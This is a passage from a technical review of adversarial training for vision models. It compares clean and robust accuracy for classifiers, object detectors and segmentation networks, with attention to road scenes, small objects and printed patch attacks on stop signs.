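On ImageNet, L is 8.5 for the same architecture, and G is 46.7 if the normal model scores about zero under attack. Hou and Liu's results support this assumption, since their normally trained networks scored at most 0.27% under 20-step PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The break-even share is then 8.5 / 55.2, or about 15%, so the normal model makes fewer errors overall unless attackers alter more than roughly one image in seven. Against the best normal model, the break-even share is 28%.

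Errors rarely cost the same, however. An attacker may choose the most harmful moment, such as when a car approaches a junction. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as one on a clean input, the condition becomes

a > L / (L + k · G)

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to a clean error | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.8% |
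| 100 | 0.18% |

The first row could apply to a hospital where the most likely attack is billing fraud. An altered scan would cost an insurer money, while an error on an ordinary scan could harm a patient. If attackers alter one image in a million, an error on an altered image must be about 180,000 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one for adversarial training to be worthwhile.

The formula can overstate the benefit of adversarial training. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the true G may be smaller. A real attacker may also have less information about the model than AutoAttack uses, in which case the normal model would keep some of its accuracy and adversarial training would add less. The formula can also understate the benefit, because it assumes a fixed attack rate, while attackers may leave a system alone if they know it resists attacks.

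The budget chosen for training matters as much as the attack rate. The next table applies the formula, with equal error costs, to Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, whose clean accuracy after normal training was 95.37%. Each row uses the same budget for training and for a 20-step PGD attack:

| Budget | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Normal model under attack | Adversarially trained model under attack | Break-even share |
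|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 50.41% | 88.55% | 1.8% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 5.44% | 81.91% | 2.7% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 0.00% | 68.66% | 6.1% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 0.00% | 45.09% | 17% |

Training at 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by only about 2 points and protects well against attacks of that size. But attackers can choose larger perturbations, and at 8/255 the same model's accuracy is only 28.29%. Training at 4/255 is a reasonable compromise here. That model scores 39.79% against attacks at 8/255, about 5 points below the model trained at 8/255, and its clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher. Training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 therefore improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter at least about 46% of the images at 8/255.

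On CIFAR-100, the break-even share for training at 8/255 is 44%, because the training lowers clean accuracy by twice as much as on CIFAR-10 and adds half as much robustness. A figure from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to other datasets, especially those of road scenes or medical scans.

### More data and larger networks

Extra data has brought the largest improvements, in line with the theory that robust learning needs more examples. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 standings include several versions of WideResNet-70-16:

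| Training data | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 2020 | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| With additional data | 2020 | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| With 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| With 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The first two entries come from the same paper. The training method also changed in the later ones, so the data may not explain the whole gain. The fifty million images, a thousand times as many as in the original training set, came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A hospital might struggle to copy this approach, because a generator trained on few examples of a rare disease may not produce accurate images of it.

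Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. Their WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images, ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 5.8 percentage points lower than that of the best normally trained model.

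Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues after training, and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation lowered the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. On CIFAR-100, the operation appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but a stronger attack lowered the result to 42.25%, slightly below the score of the network without the operation.

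Larger networks have higher clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists models trained with the same method and 1 million synthetic images. Their clean and robust accuracies are 56.87% and 28.50% for the small PreActResNet-18, 62.41% and 32.06% for WideResNet-28-10, and 63.56% and 34.64% for WideResNet-70-16. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for XCiT, a family of vision transformers, on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. Going from 26 to 104 million parameters raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 43.1% to 49.6%, but clean accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.8%.

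Much larger models have achieved higher accuracy under attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a network with one billion parameters, trained on one billion images, compared with 62.1% for the most robust ImageNet model in VanillaBench. Few carmakers or hospitals could train such a model themselves, and running it in a car would be difficult because the system must process many frames per second.

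A larger robust model can be more accurate without having a smaller accuracy loss, because size also helps normal training. In Hou and Liu's experiments at 8/255, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger WideResNet-28-10 reduced the loss from 11.0 to 9.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 19.8 to 18.1 on CIFAR-100, but increased it from 8.9 to 10.0 on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Mixed classifiers and newer training methods

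MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a normal ResNet-152 and a robust WideResNet-70-16 without further training. According to RobustBench, it reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. The mixture's clean accuracy is therefore almost 8 points higher, and its robust accuracy less than 1 point lower. By the break-even formula, if all errors are equally serious, the single network would be better only if attackers altered more than about 90% of all images.

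Another mixture adds a small network to help combine the two classifiers, and scores 85.21% and 38.72%. Both mixtures need two networks to process every image, which takes more time and memory. Their measured robustness depends on how well testers attack the combination. RobustBench's figure for MixedNUTS comes from an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which makes it more credible than a score from the standard version alone.

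Changes to the training objective have achieved less. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) compared a model's logits on clean and attacked images after adversarial training. The logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They concluded that training pushes too hard for identical outputs on these difficult images, and added a term that makes the output change in proportion to the perturbation. A simpler explanation may be that an image close to a decision boundary needs only a small change in logits to cross it, so successful attacks would show smaller changes anyway.

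Wang and colleagues combined a similar idea with weaker attacks on images near the boundary. Their method attacks two augmented versions of an image, such as two different crops, and blends the results. It then trains the network so that its output on the blended image matches a blend of its outputs on the two unattacked versions. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% robust accuracy, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for ordinary PGD training. With WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy hardly changed.

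Their comparison with earlier methods shows that progress has been slow. On PreActResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging, a technique from 2018, reaches 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy. Wang and Liu's method reaches 82.27% and 50.75%, and the best version by Wang and colleagues reaches 82.76% and 51.65%. The average of the two scores has risen by only half a point since the 2018 technique, which has the highest clean accuracy of the three.

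Hou and Liu tried to avoid fixing a single trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Their network takes the expected perturbation budget as a second input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features, while the rest of the network stays the same. During training, the budget varies between 0 and 8/255. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network reaches 93.85% on clean images when the budget input is 0, which is 1.2 points lower than with normal training. With the input at 8/255, it scores 45.16% under an attack of that size.

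The two results use different settings, so getting both would require knowing whether an attack is under way. If the budget input is 0 and an attack at 8/255 arrives, accuracy falls to 11.68%. If the budget input stays at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44%, still better than the 84.07% of ordinary adversarial training, and robust accuracy is also 2 points higher. The benefit does not carry over to every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet with WideResNet-28-10, the new network scores 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a model trained at that budget. Hou and Liu leave the problem of an unknown budget to future work.

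### Uneven losses across classes

Average accuracy can hide a severe loss in one class, especially a rare one. An average loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet could mean 8.5 points in each of the 1,000 classes, or 85 points in 100 of them and none in the rest. VanillaBench doesn't report accuracy by class, so its results can't distinguish these cases. Detection scores can likewise hide a failure to detect small objects.

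Some indirect evidence suggests that adversarial training reduces accuracy more when classes are hard to tell apart. At 8/255, Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10 lost twice as much accuracy on CIFAR-100, which includes classes as similar as maple and oak trees, as on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class, which may be the real reason for the larger loss.

Before replacing a normal model with a robust one, a team should therefore compare their accuracy on each class and weight each error by its consequences. The break-even formula also works for a single class. If a robust model loses 20 points on clean images of pedestrians and gains 40 points under attack, the break-even share for pedestrians is 33%, regardless of the average over all classes.

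### Worse warnings of possible errors

A model's errors can do less damage if it flags uncertain predictions. A hospital could send those scans to a radiologist, and a car could slow down. This approach, called selective classification, works only if wrong predictions tend to receive higher uncertainty scores than right ones.

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested this ranking for several adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their main metric, AUGRC, is the share of images that a model accepts but misclassifies, averaged over all possible rejection thresholds, so lower is better. Higher accuracy did not reliably improve AUGRC. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, TRADES was more accurate than plain adversarial training on clean images (85.63% against 84.42%) and under AutoAttack (53.28% against 52.07%), but its AUGRC was worse on both,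 at 3.32 against 3.09 on clean images and 12.46 against 12.20 under attack.

If at most 5% of accepted answers may be wrong, the best of three strong methods tested could accept only 26% of attacked images, and the worst only 18%. A person or a backup system would have to handle the rest, which is at least 74% of the images.

Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training to improve the ranking. The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each class instead of ordinary logits. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With three classes and evidence of 17, 0 and 0, the values become 18, 1 and 1, so the first class has a probability of 90%. With no evidence, each class has a probability of one third, and the model would reject the image as uncertain. During training, the attack looks for the perturbation that most changes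 the logarithms of these values, and the loss penalises that change.

On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, the new method raised the average of clean and robust accuracy to 71.84%, from 70.29% for the best earlier method for balancing accuracy and uncertainty. It also lowered the average AUGRC from 7.68 to 6.52. Both differences are larger than the variation between training runs, but the tests did not include road scenes, medical scans or even ImageNet.

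They also compare adversarially trained models only with each other, so they do not show that adversarial training makes uncertainty estimates worse than normal training does. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) argues that adversarial training makes these estimates safer under attack. It considers attackers who try to make a model seem too unsure to be useful, or falsely confident so that nobody checks its answer. Its theory and its tests of RobustBench models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet indicate that training against ordinary adversarial examples also protects against these attacks. The two findings are compatible, because adversarial training may make uncertainty scores harder to manipulate even if the most accurate of the resulting models does not necessarily have the scores that best identify its errors.

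## Experiments on road-scene detection and segmentation

Driving systems rely mainly on detectors and segmentation models, because they must locate each pedestrian and identify which pixels are road. Adversarial training usually lowers these models' scores on clean images more than it lowers classifiers' scores, although points of AP50 or mIoU are not directly comparable to points of accuracy. Nearly all the attacks in this section slightly change every pixel of a camera image.

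Most of the detector experiments use PASCAL VOC or MS-COCO, two collections of general photographs. Their classes, 20 in VOC and 80 in COCO, include people and cars but also sofas and birds, so these experiments give only indirect evidence about road scenes. A few detector studies use driving data, and the segmentation experiments include some on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a car.

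### Attacking the class or the box

An attack on both a detector's class loss and its box loss has to raise them with a single perturbation, but making a pixel brighter may raise the class loss and lower the box loss. If the attack simply adds the two losses, their gradients partly cancel, and it may be weaker than an attack on the class loss alone. A model also learns little when trained on weak attacks.

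Two training methods try to resolve the conflict. MTD, from 2019, takes the larger of the two losses for each object i and ignores the smaller:

Σᵢ max( L_class,ᵢ , L_box,ᵢ )

If a pedestrian has a class loss of 0.5 and a box loss of 1.2, the next attack step works on the box. CWAT, from 2021, keeps both losses but gives each object a weight wᵢ that depends on how many objects of its class are in the image:

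Σᵢ wᵢ · ( L_class,ᵢ + L_box,ᵢ )

In a street scene with ten parked cars and one pedestrian, an unweighted attack would mostly target the cars, and training against it would mostly make the model more robust at detecting cars. The weights correct for this imbalance.

Li and colleagues compared both methods with plain adversarial training, which adds the losses without weights. They trained Faster R-CNN on the 16,551 training images of VOC and attacked it at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives AP50, and the combined attack uses the CWAT loss:

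| Training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |

All three methods lose more than 20 points on clean images, and their scores under each attack are within about 1 point of each other. The loss functions do seem to conflict, since the combined attack does less damage than the class attack alone, but resolving that conflict during training didn't produce a more robust detector.

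The box attack looks much less dangerous than the class attack, partly because AP50 counts loosely placed boxes as correct. A box of the right size can shift sideways by a third of its width before its IoU with the true box falls below 0.5. For a Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues trained adversarially on COCO at 4/255, the box attack lowered AP50 from 49.3 to 40.5 (18%), but it lowered average precision at a required IoU of 0.75 from 31.6 to 17.0 (46%). A car that estimates the distance to another vehicle from the height of that vehicle's box needs accurate boxes, so AP50 may understate the danger.

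AARD, a 2022 defence whose published code is called RobustDet, tried to avoid losing accuracy on clean images by judging whether each image was clean or attacked and handling the two kinds differently. As noted earlier, its AP50 under attack fell from a reported 41.5 to 0.7 when Li and colleagues used smaller attack steps. The idea is at fault as much as the execution, because an attacker can target the component that distinguishes clean images from attacked ones.

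### Starting from a robust backbone

A detector consists of a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into boxes and classes. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then fine-tune the whole detector on a smaller detection dataset. MTD, CWAT and AARD all started with normally trained backbones and used adversarial examples only during fine-tuning.

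Li and colleagues started instead from a ResNet-50 that earlier researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet. They fine-tuned the detector with "free" adversarial training and gave the backbone a tenth of the head's learning rate so that it would keep most of what it had learned. Clean AP50 on VOC rose from 58.5 to 69.7, and AP50 under the class attack rose from 19.0 to 32.2. The accuracy lost on clean images therefore fell from 21.9 points to 10.7.

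The recipe changed several things at once, but the paper also varied them one at a time. The first four rows below use the same optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights:

| Backbone | Learning rate of the backbone | Clean AP50 | AP50 under class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Robust | Zero | 61.9 | 28.8 |
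| Robust, different optimiser | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Changing the backbone alone adds 10 of the 13 points of robustness. In the fourth row, the backbone was frozen after ImageNet training and the detector still reached 28.8 under attack, so almost all of its robustness must have come from photographs unrelated to detection. The backbone can also lose what it learned. With the optimiser from the last row and the full learning rate, the scores were only 54.2 and 21.2.

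Two explanations seem plausible, and both may be right. Robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for a simple case, and ImageNet has many times more images than VOC. Training ten times longer on VOC from a normal backbone brought only small gains that then levelled off, so the limit seems to be the number of images rather than training time. The second explanation, suggested by Li and colleagues, is that a small perturbation tends to grow as it passes through the layers of a network. If the early layers amplify it, the head receives badly distorted features, which adversarial training of the head can do little to correct.

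The results on COCO also suggest that robustness depends largely on the backbone. Li and colleagues trained three detectors with very different heads on the same robust ResNet-50, and their AP50 under the class attack at 4/255 was between 25.2 and 27.7. Replacing the backbone of Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size that is more robust on ImageNet, raised AP50 under this attack from 25.5 to 32.4. Clean AP50 also rose from 49.3 to 55.4, still below the 62.2 of a normally trained Faster R-CNN with the older backbone.

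Developers can also choose how much clean accuracy to give up by changing m, the number of times "free" adversarial training repeats each batch. The recipe uses m = 4. With m = 2, clean AP50 was 75.7, less than 5 points below normal training, and AP50 under the class attack was 25.7. Both scores were higher than those of any method that starts from a normal backbone. If AP50 is treated as the share of correct answers, which is only roughly right, the break-even formula gives 54% for plain adversarial training, 25% for the recipe with m = 4 and 16% with m = 2. Ten-step PGD training took about ten times as long as the recipe and gave nearly the same result, with AP50 of 68.9 on clean images and 32.4 under attack.

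Robust backbones for many architectures are free to download, so a carmaker could skip adversarial training on ImageNet, which takes three to four times as long as normal training. But in the paper's black-box tests, adversarial examples built on one detector worked better against detectors with the same backbone than against those with a different one. If several carmakers used the same public backbone, an attacker could use a free copy of it to build adversarial examples against their detectors.

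### Segmentation models that only looked robust

Segmentation seemed for some years to be an exception to the trade-off. Two adversarial training methods for it, DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT, reported useful robustness and almost no loss on clean images. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found this suspicious and tested the models again with a stronger set of attacks. The table gives their results at 8/255 for DeepLabv3, a common segmentation network, on Cityscapes. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label, and SegPGD is a version of PGD adapted to segmentation:

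| Training | Share of attacked images in training | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked | Pixel accuracy, clean | Pixel accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 67.0 | 0.0 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 50% | 64.0 | 0.04 | 92.8 | 0.04 |
| PGD | 50% | 63.3 | 0.01 | 92.6 | 0.01 |
| SegPGD | 50% | 59.9 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 100% | 34.8 | 15.7 | 84.7 | 48.4 |
| SegPGD | 100% | 33.3 | 20.7 | 84.0 | 68.8 |

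The models trained on half clean and half attacked images kept their clean accuracy because they gained no robustness. They probably gained none because they could keep using nonrobust features on the clean images while learning to withstand only the short, weak attack used on the rest. Training only on attacked images gives some robustness but halves the clean mIoU. By the break-even formula, with mIoU as a rough substitute for the share of correct answers, SegPGD training would improve overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than about 62% of all images.

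Weak attacks had hidden the problem. To ruin a segmentation of a Cityscapes image, which Halmosi and colleagues scaled down to 1,024 by 512 pixels, an attack has to change the labels of about half a million pixels at once. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why ordinary PGD is bad at this. It follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, summed over all pixels. For a single pixel, the gradient with respect to the logit of the correct class is

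p − 1

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A pixel that the model still gets right with p = 0.9 contributes a gradient of size 0.1. A pixel that the attack has already flipped, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99. The attack therefore puts most of its effort into pixels where it has already won.

Croce and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with three other losses. One leaves out pixels that are already misclassified. Another also gives more weight to pixels from rare classes, because mIoU counts all classes equally. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and its gradient shrinks to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong. Because attacks sometimes got stuck, each attack runs its first 90 steps with twice the permitted perturbation budget, the next 90 with one and a half times the budget,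 and the last 120 within the permitted budget. Their test, called SEA, runs all three attacks and keeps the worst result. With a budget of only 2/255, it reduced the pixel accuracy of a DDC-AT model on VOC from 92.8% to 0.2%.

Halmosi and colleagues combined a four-attack version of SEA with six other attacks, two of them their own, and kept the most damaging of the ten results for each image. One older attack, DAG, lowered the mIoU of the DDC-AT model on Cityscapes only from 49.6 to 45.3 when it used a small step size. (These two figures average the mIoU of individual images, so they differ from those in the table.) Testing with DAG alone would have made the model look very robust, but one of the new attacks lowered the score to 0.6. For the model trained only on SegPGD images, the strongest single attack lowered the score to 23.1, and all ten together lowered it to 21.8. That figure is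 still an upper bound, and a less reliable one than AutoAttack gives for classifiers, because all ten attacks rely on gradients and could overestimate the robustness of a model whose gradients are masked. Croce and colleagues name the lack of a gradient-free attack as a limitation of SEA, although they consider gradient masking uncommon after adversarial training.

Adversarial training roughly halved mIoU on street scenes, but results on VOC suggest that much of this loss comes from the way the models were trained. On VOC too, SegPGD training on attacked images alone sharply lowered the clean mIoU of PSPNet, another segmentation network, from 68.9 to 23.3. Croce and colleagues also trained a PSPNet on VOC, but they started from a robust ImageNet backbone, used a training budget of 4/255 and ran five PGD steps per image. Their model scored 68.9 on clean images, 47.7 under attack at 4/255 and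 11.2 at 8/255. The two studies differ in too many details to say which change helped most, but they used the same network and the same general type of image.

With the newer ConvNeXt-T backbone, the loss nearly disappears:

| Training on VOC, ConvNeXt-T | PGD steps | mIoU, clean | mIoU at 4/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 77.2 | – | – |
| Adversarial, normal backbone | 2 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
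| Adversarial, robust backbone | 2 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Adversarial, normal backbone | 5 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 5 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |

The model in the last row loses 2 points of clean mIoU and keeps 64.9 at 4/255. The model in the second row trained only on attacked images but learned nothing useful, because two PGD steps were too weak an attack for a network that started without any robustness. The same two-step training did work with six times as many epochs, reaching 59.6 at 4/255.

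VOC is an easy case for segmentation, since 74% of the pixels in its validation set are background. ADE20K is closer to a street, with varied indoor and outdoor scenes and many more classes. On ADE20K, using the robust backbone raised clean mIoU after adversarial training from 26.1 to 31.7, and mIoU at 4/255 from 12.8 to 17.2. A model trained on attacks too weak to make it robust scored 36.4 on clean images, so the robust model's clean mIoU was about 5 points lower. The VOC and ADE20K results make it likely that a good part of the 34-point loss is avoidable, and running the same recipe on Cityscapes would show how much.

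### Small and distant objects

The slight drop in accuracy on VOC hides a problem with small objects that shows up when the scores are averaged differently. The usual mIoU pools the pixels of each class over the whole test set before computing the overlap. Suppose one test image shows a pedestrian covering 10,000 pixels and another shows one covering 100. If the model segments the large pedestrian perfectly and misses the small one completely, the pooled IoU is 10,000 / 10,100, or 99%. Computing the IoU for each image and then averaging gives 50%.

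Halmosi and colleagues calculated both scores for one of Croce and colleagues' robust ConvNeXt models on VOC at 8/255. On clean images, the pooled mIoU was 72.1 and the average over images was 74.1. Under attack, they fell to 32.8 and 13.2. In their example pictures, the attack removes small birds completely from the predicted segmentation but leaves much of a large bird. The model seems to have learned to be more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones.

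Detectors have the same weakness. The next table gives results by object size for Faster R-CNN on COCO, where Li and colleagues used a robust backbone and a budget of 4/255. The scores are average precision, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, clean | 24.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |
| Adversarial training, clean | 15.0 | 32.4 | 40.7 |
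| Adversarial training, class attack | 5.6 | 14.9 | 22.2 |

Li and colleagues concluded that robustness at each object size follows clean accuracy at that size. This is broadly true, but small objects also lose a larger share of their score at every stage. Adversarial training removes 38% of the clean score for small objects and 23% for large ones. The class attack then removes 63% of what remains for small objects and 45% for large ones. Most of the new errors under attack are missed objects and background mistaken for objects.

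This is probably partly because the correct label for a small object depends on only a few hundred pixels, while the attacker can also alter the thousands of surrounding pixels that the network uses as context. In segmentation, the training loss adds to the problem because it usually weights every pixel equally. An object of 100 pixels then contributes about 0.02% of the loss for a 1,024-by-512 image, so protecting it barely lowers the loss.

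For a driving system, the small objects are often the distant pedestrians. The height of an object in the image, in pixels, is

h = f · H / Z

where H is its real height, Z its distance and f the focal length of the camera in pixels. With f = 1,000, which for an image 1,024 pixels wide corresponds to a view of about 54 degrees, a person 1.75 metres tall at a distance of 50 metres is 35 pixels high. Such a person covers perhaps 500 pixels, and COCO counts anything under 1,024 pixels as small. A car at 80 km/h covers those 50 metres in a little over two seconds.

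An attack that hides a pedestrian at 50 metres may fail at 20, because the person appears two and a half times as tall and the car has seen many frames in between. But the two seconds between those distances are when braking is most useful. Scores on clean images may matter more than scores on attacked ones, because the 38% loss on small objects occurs on every drive, whether or not there is an attack. COCO's small objects also include distant birds and sports balls, so the loss for pedestrians alone could be higher or lower.

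The Cityscapes results fit this pattern without proving it. SegPGD training lowered clean pixel accuracy by only 9 points but halved mIoU, which means the damage falls mainly on classes with few pixels, such as pedestrians and traffic signs. However, the average over images doesn't reveal a size bias, since under attack it is 21.8 for the SegPGD model, slightly above the pooled 20.7. This average may be the wrong measure for streets, because near and distant pedestrians often appear in the same image, and the near ones dominate its pedestrian score. A test for distant pedestrians would have to score each person separately and sort the results by size or distance.

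### Detectors tested on driving data

KITTI is a driving dataset in which detectors have to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, used it to test an alternative to adversarial training that limits how strongly a network can react to any change in its input. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

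where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 size. The constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a change may together enlarge it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot enlarge it at all. LipSSD is a version of SSD, an older and simpler detector than Faster R-CNN. It holds nearly all its layers to a constant of 1 by using weights that can rotate the features but not stretch them. The part that predicts the boxes has no such limit, so the method gives no mathematical guarantee for the detector as a whole. A looser variant, SLipSSD, allows larger constants for the sake of accuracy.

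Neither variant saw any adversarial examples in training. The table gives AP50, with an ℓ2 budget of 1 for the attacks on KITTI:

| Detector | VOC, clean | KITTI, clean | KITTI, class attack | KITTI, box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| LipSSD | 56.6 | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 |

SLipSSD more than doubles the robustness of SSD on KITTI without lowering clean AP50, although the same design loses 13.6 points on VOC. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on datasets like VOC. KITTI has three classes that look different from one another, while VOC has 20, so the result agrees with the theoretical expectation that robustness reduces accuracy less when classes are far apart. The result is encouraging for road scenes, but the attack budget is tiny. Spread evenly over an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels,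 an ℓ2 budget of 1 changes each colour value by about a seventh of one step out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps would take an ℓ2 budget of about 56. With a budget of 3, the box attack left LipSSD with a score of 48.9 and SSD with 7.0. The scores are also averages over the three classes, so they do not show whether distant pedestrians were detected as well as nearby cars.

On VOC, Lébé and colleagues combined their design with MTD training and used a budget of 5. The combination scored 61.2 on clean images, compared with 64.1 for an ordinary SSD with MTD training. It was also slightly weaker against the class and box attacks that MTD trains on. But against an attack designed to make the detector mislabel objects, which neither model was trained on, it scored 53.7 and the ordinary SSD scored 38.4. Limiting the network's sensitivity may therefore provide some of the robustness that adversarial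 training does not.

The same experiments also suggest that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on details of the network. An MTD-trained SSD with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales features using the statistics of each batch, scored only 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the class attack. Without those layers, it scored 64.1 and 16.8. A team that tried only the first version might have concluded that adversarial training reduced its detector's accuracy far too much.

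Researchers have also used adversarial examples to train a model that drives real cars. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, whose main model estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. They altered only the part of the image that shows this vehicle. When the vehicle was within 20 metres, AutoAttack's improved version of PGD changed the estimated distance by 34.5 metres on average. After they retrained the model on a mixture of four kinds of attacked images, the average error was 5.8 metres.

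The improvement is probably much smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues retrained the model on a fixed collection of attacked frames and tested it on other frames from the same collection. Adversarial training, as this field defines it, generates new attacks against the model as it learns, and a sound test would have attacked the retrained model directly. Retraining on frames with only random noise reduced the error under the same attack to 7.4 metres, almost as much as the mixture did. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues had found with handwritten digits that random noise gives hardly any protection against attacks built for the specific model. The stored attacks therefore seem to have fitted the original weights so closely that almost any retraining would have spoiled them.

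Chen and colleagues also report a loss of accuracy at long range, where the retrained model underestimated distances by up to 43 metres. This error could make a car brake hard for a vehicle that is still far away. However, the figure comes only from frames with random noise and a vehicle 60 to 80 metres ahead. Under the other three kinds of attack, the average error at that distance was below 1.5 metres. These averages also let overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the paper gives no score for the retrained model on clean frames, so how much accuracy the model lost remains unknown.

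In the same study, a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector scored an AP50 of 95.1 under the improved PGD attack and 70.5 under random noise before any retraining. A gradient attack that does less harm than noise has almost certainly gone wrong, perhaps because of a poor choice of loss or budget. After retraining on the mixture, the detector's score under the PGD attack fell to 87.9. Neither PGD score is much evidence of how well adversarial training protects stop-sign recognition.

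Newer driving systems often merge images from several cameras into one view of the road from above before detecting objects. *SABER* (2025) describes an attack on BEVDet, a detector of this type. To test a defence, the study fine-tuned the detector for two epochs with 10% of the training data replaced by images altered by 20-step PGD at 8/255. The fine-tuned detector's scores still fell sharply when the test scenes contained an adversarial object, a three-dimensional shape designed to disrupt detection. This light training against faint pixel changes did not protect the detector from a visible object, even one optimised on the normal detector and not adapted to the fine-tuned one.

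## Experiments with stickers, patches and attacks not seen in training

The failed defence in *SABER* shows that robustness to one attack may not extend to another. This matters on roads because few attackers can edit the images inside a car's computer, but it is easy to put a printed sticker on a sign.

### How a printed patch differs from a faint change

A printed patch alters a small part of the scene, but it can alter that part completely. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, write the attacked image as

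x_adv = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

Here P is the printed pattern, and A scales and tilts it to fit the object. The mask M is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Colour values inside the mask can be anything from 0 to 255, and pixels outside it stay the same. The usual limit for faint changes lets each colour value move by at most 8.

The attacker has to choose the pattern before the car arrives, so the same print must work at many distances and angles and in different light. Attackers optimise the pattern for its average effect over random variations of these conditions, a technique called expectation over transformation. They also penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The patch's size in the image varies greatly with distance. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 30 centimetres wide appears 15 pixels wide at 20 metres and 60 pixels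 wide at 5 metres.

Wu and colleagues fixed a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector beyond 12 metres. The detector failed in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. In the last few metres the failure rate fell to 46%, because the researchers had used few close-ups when optimising the patch.

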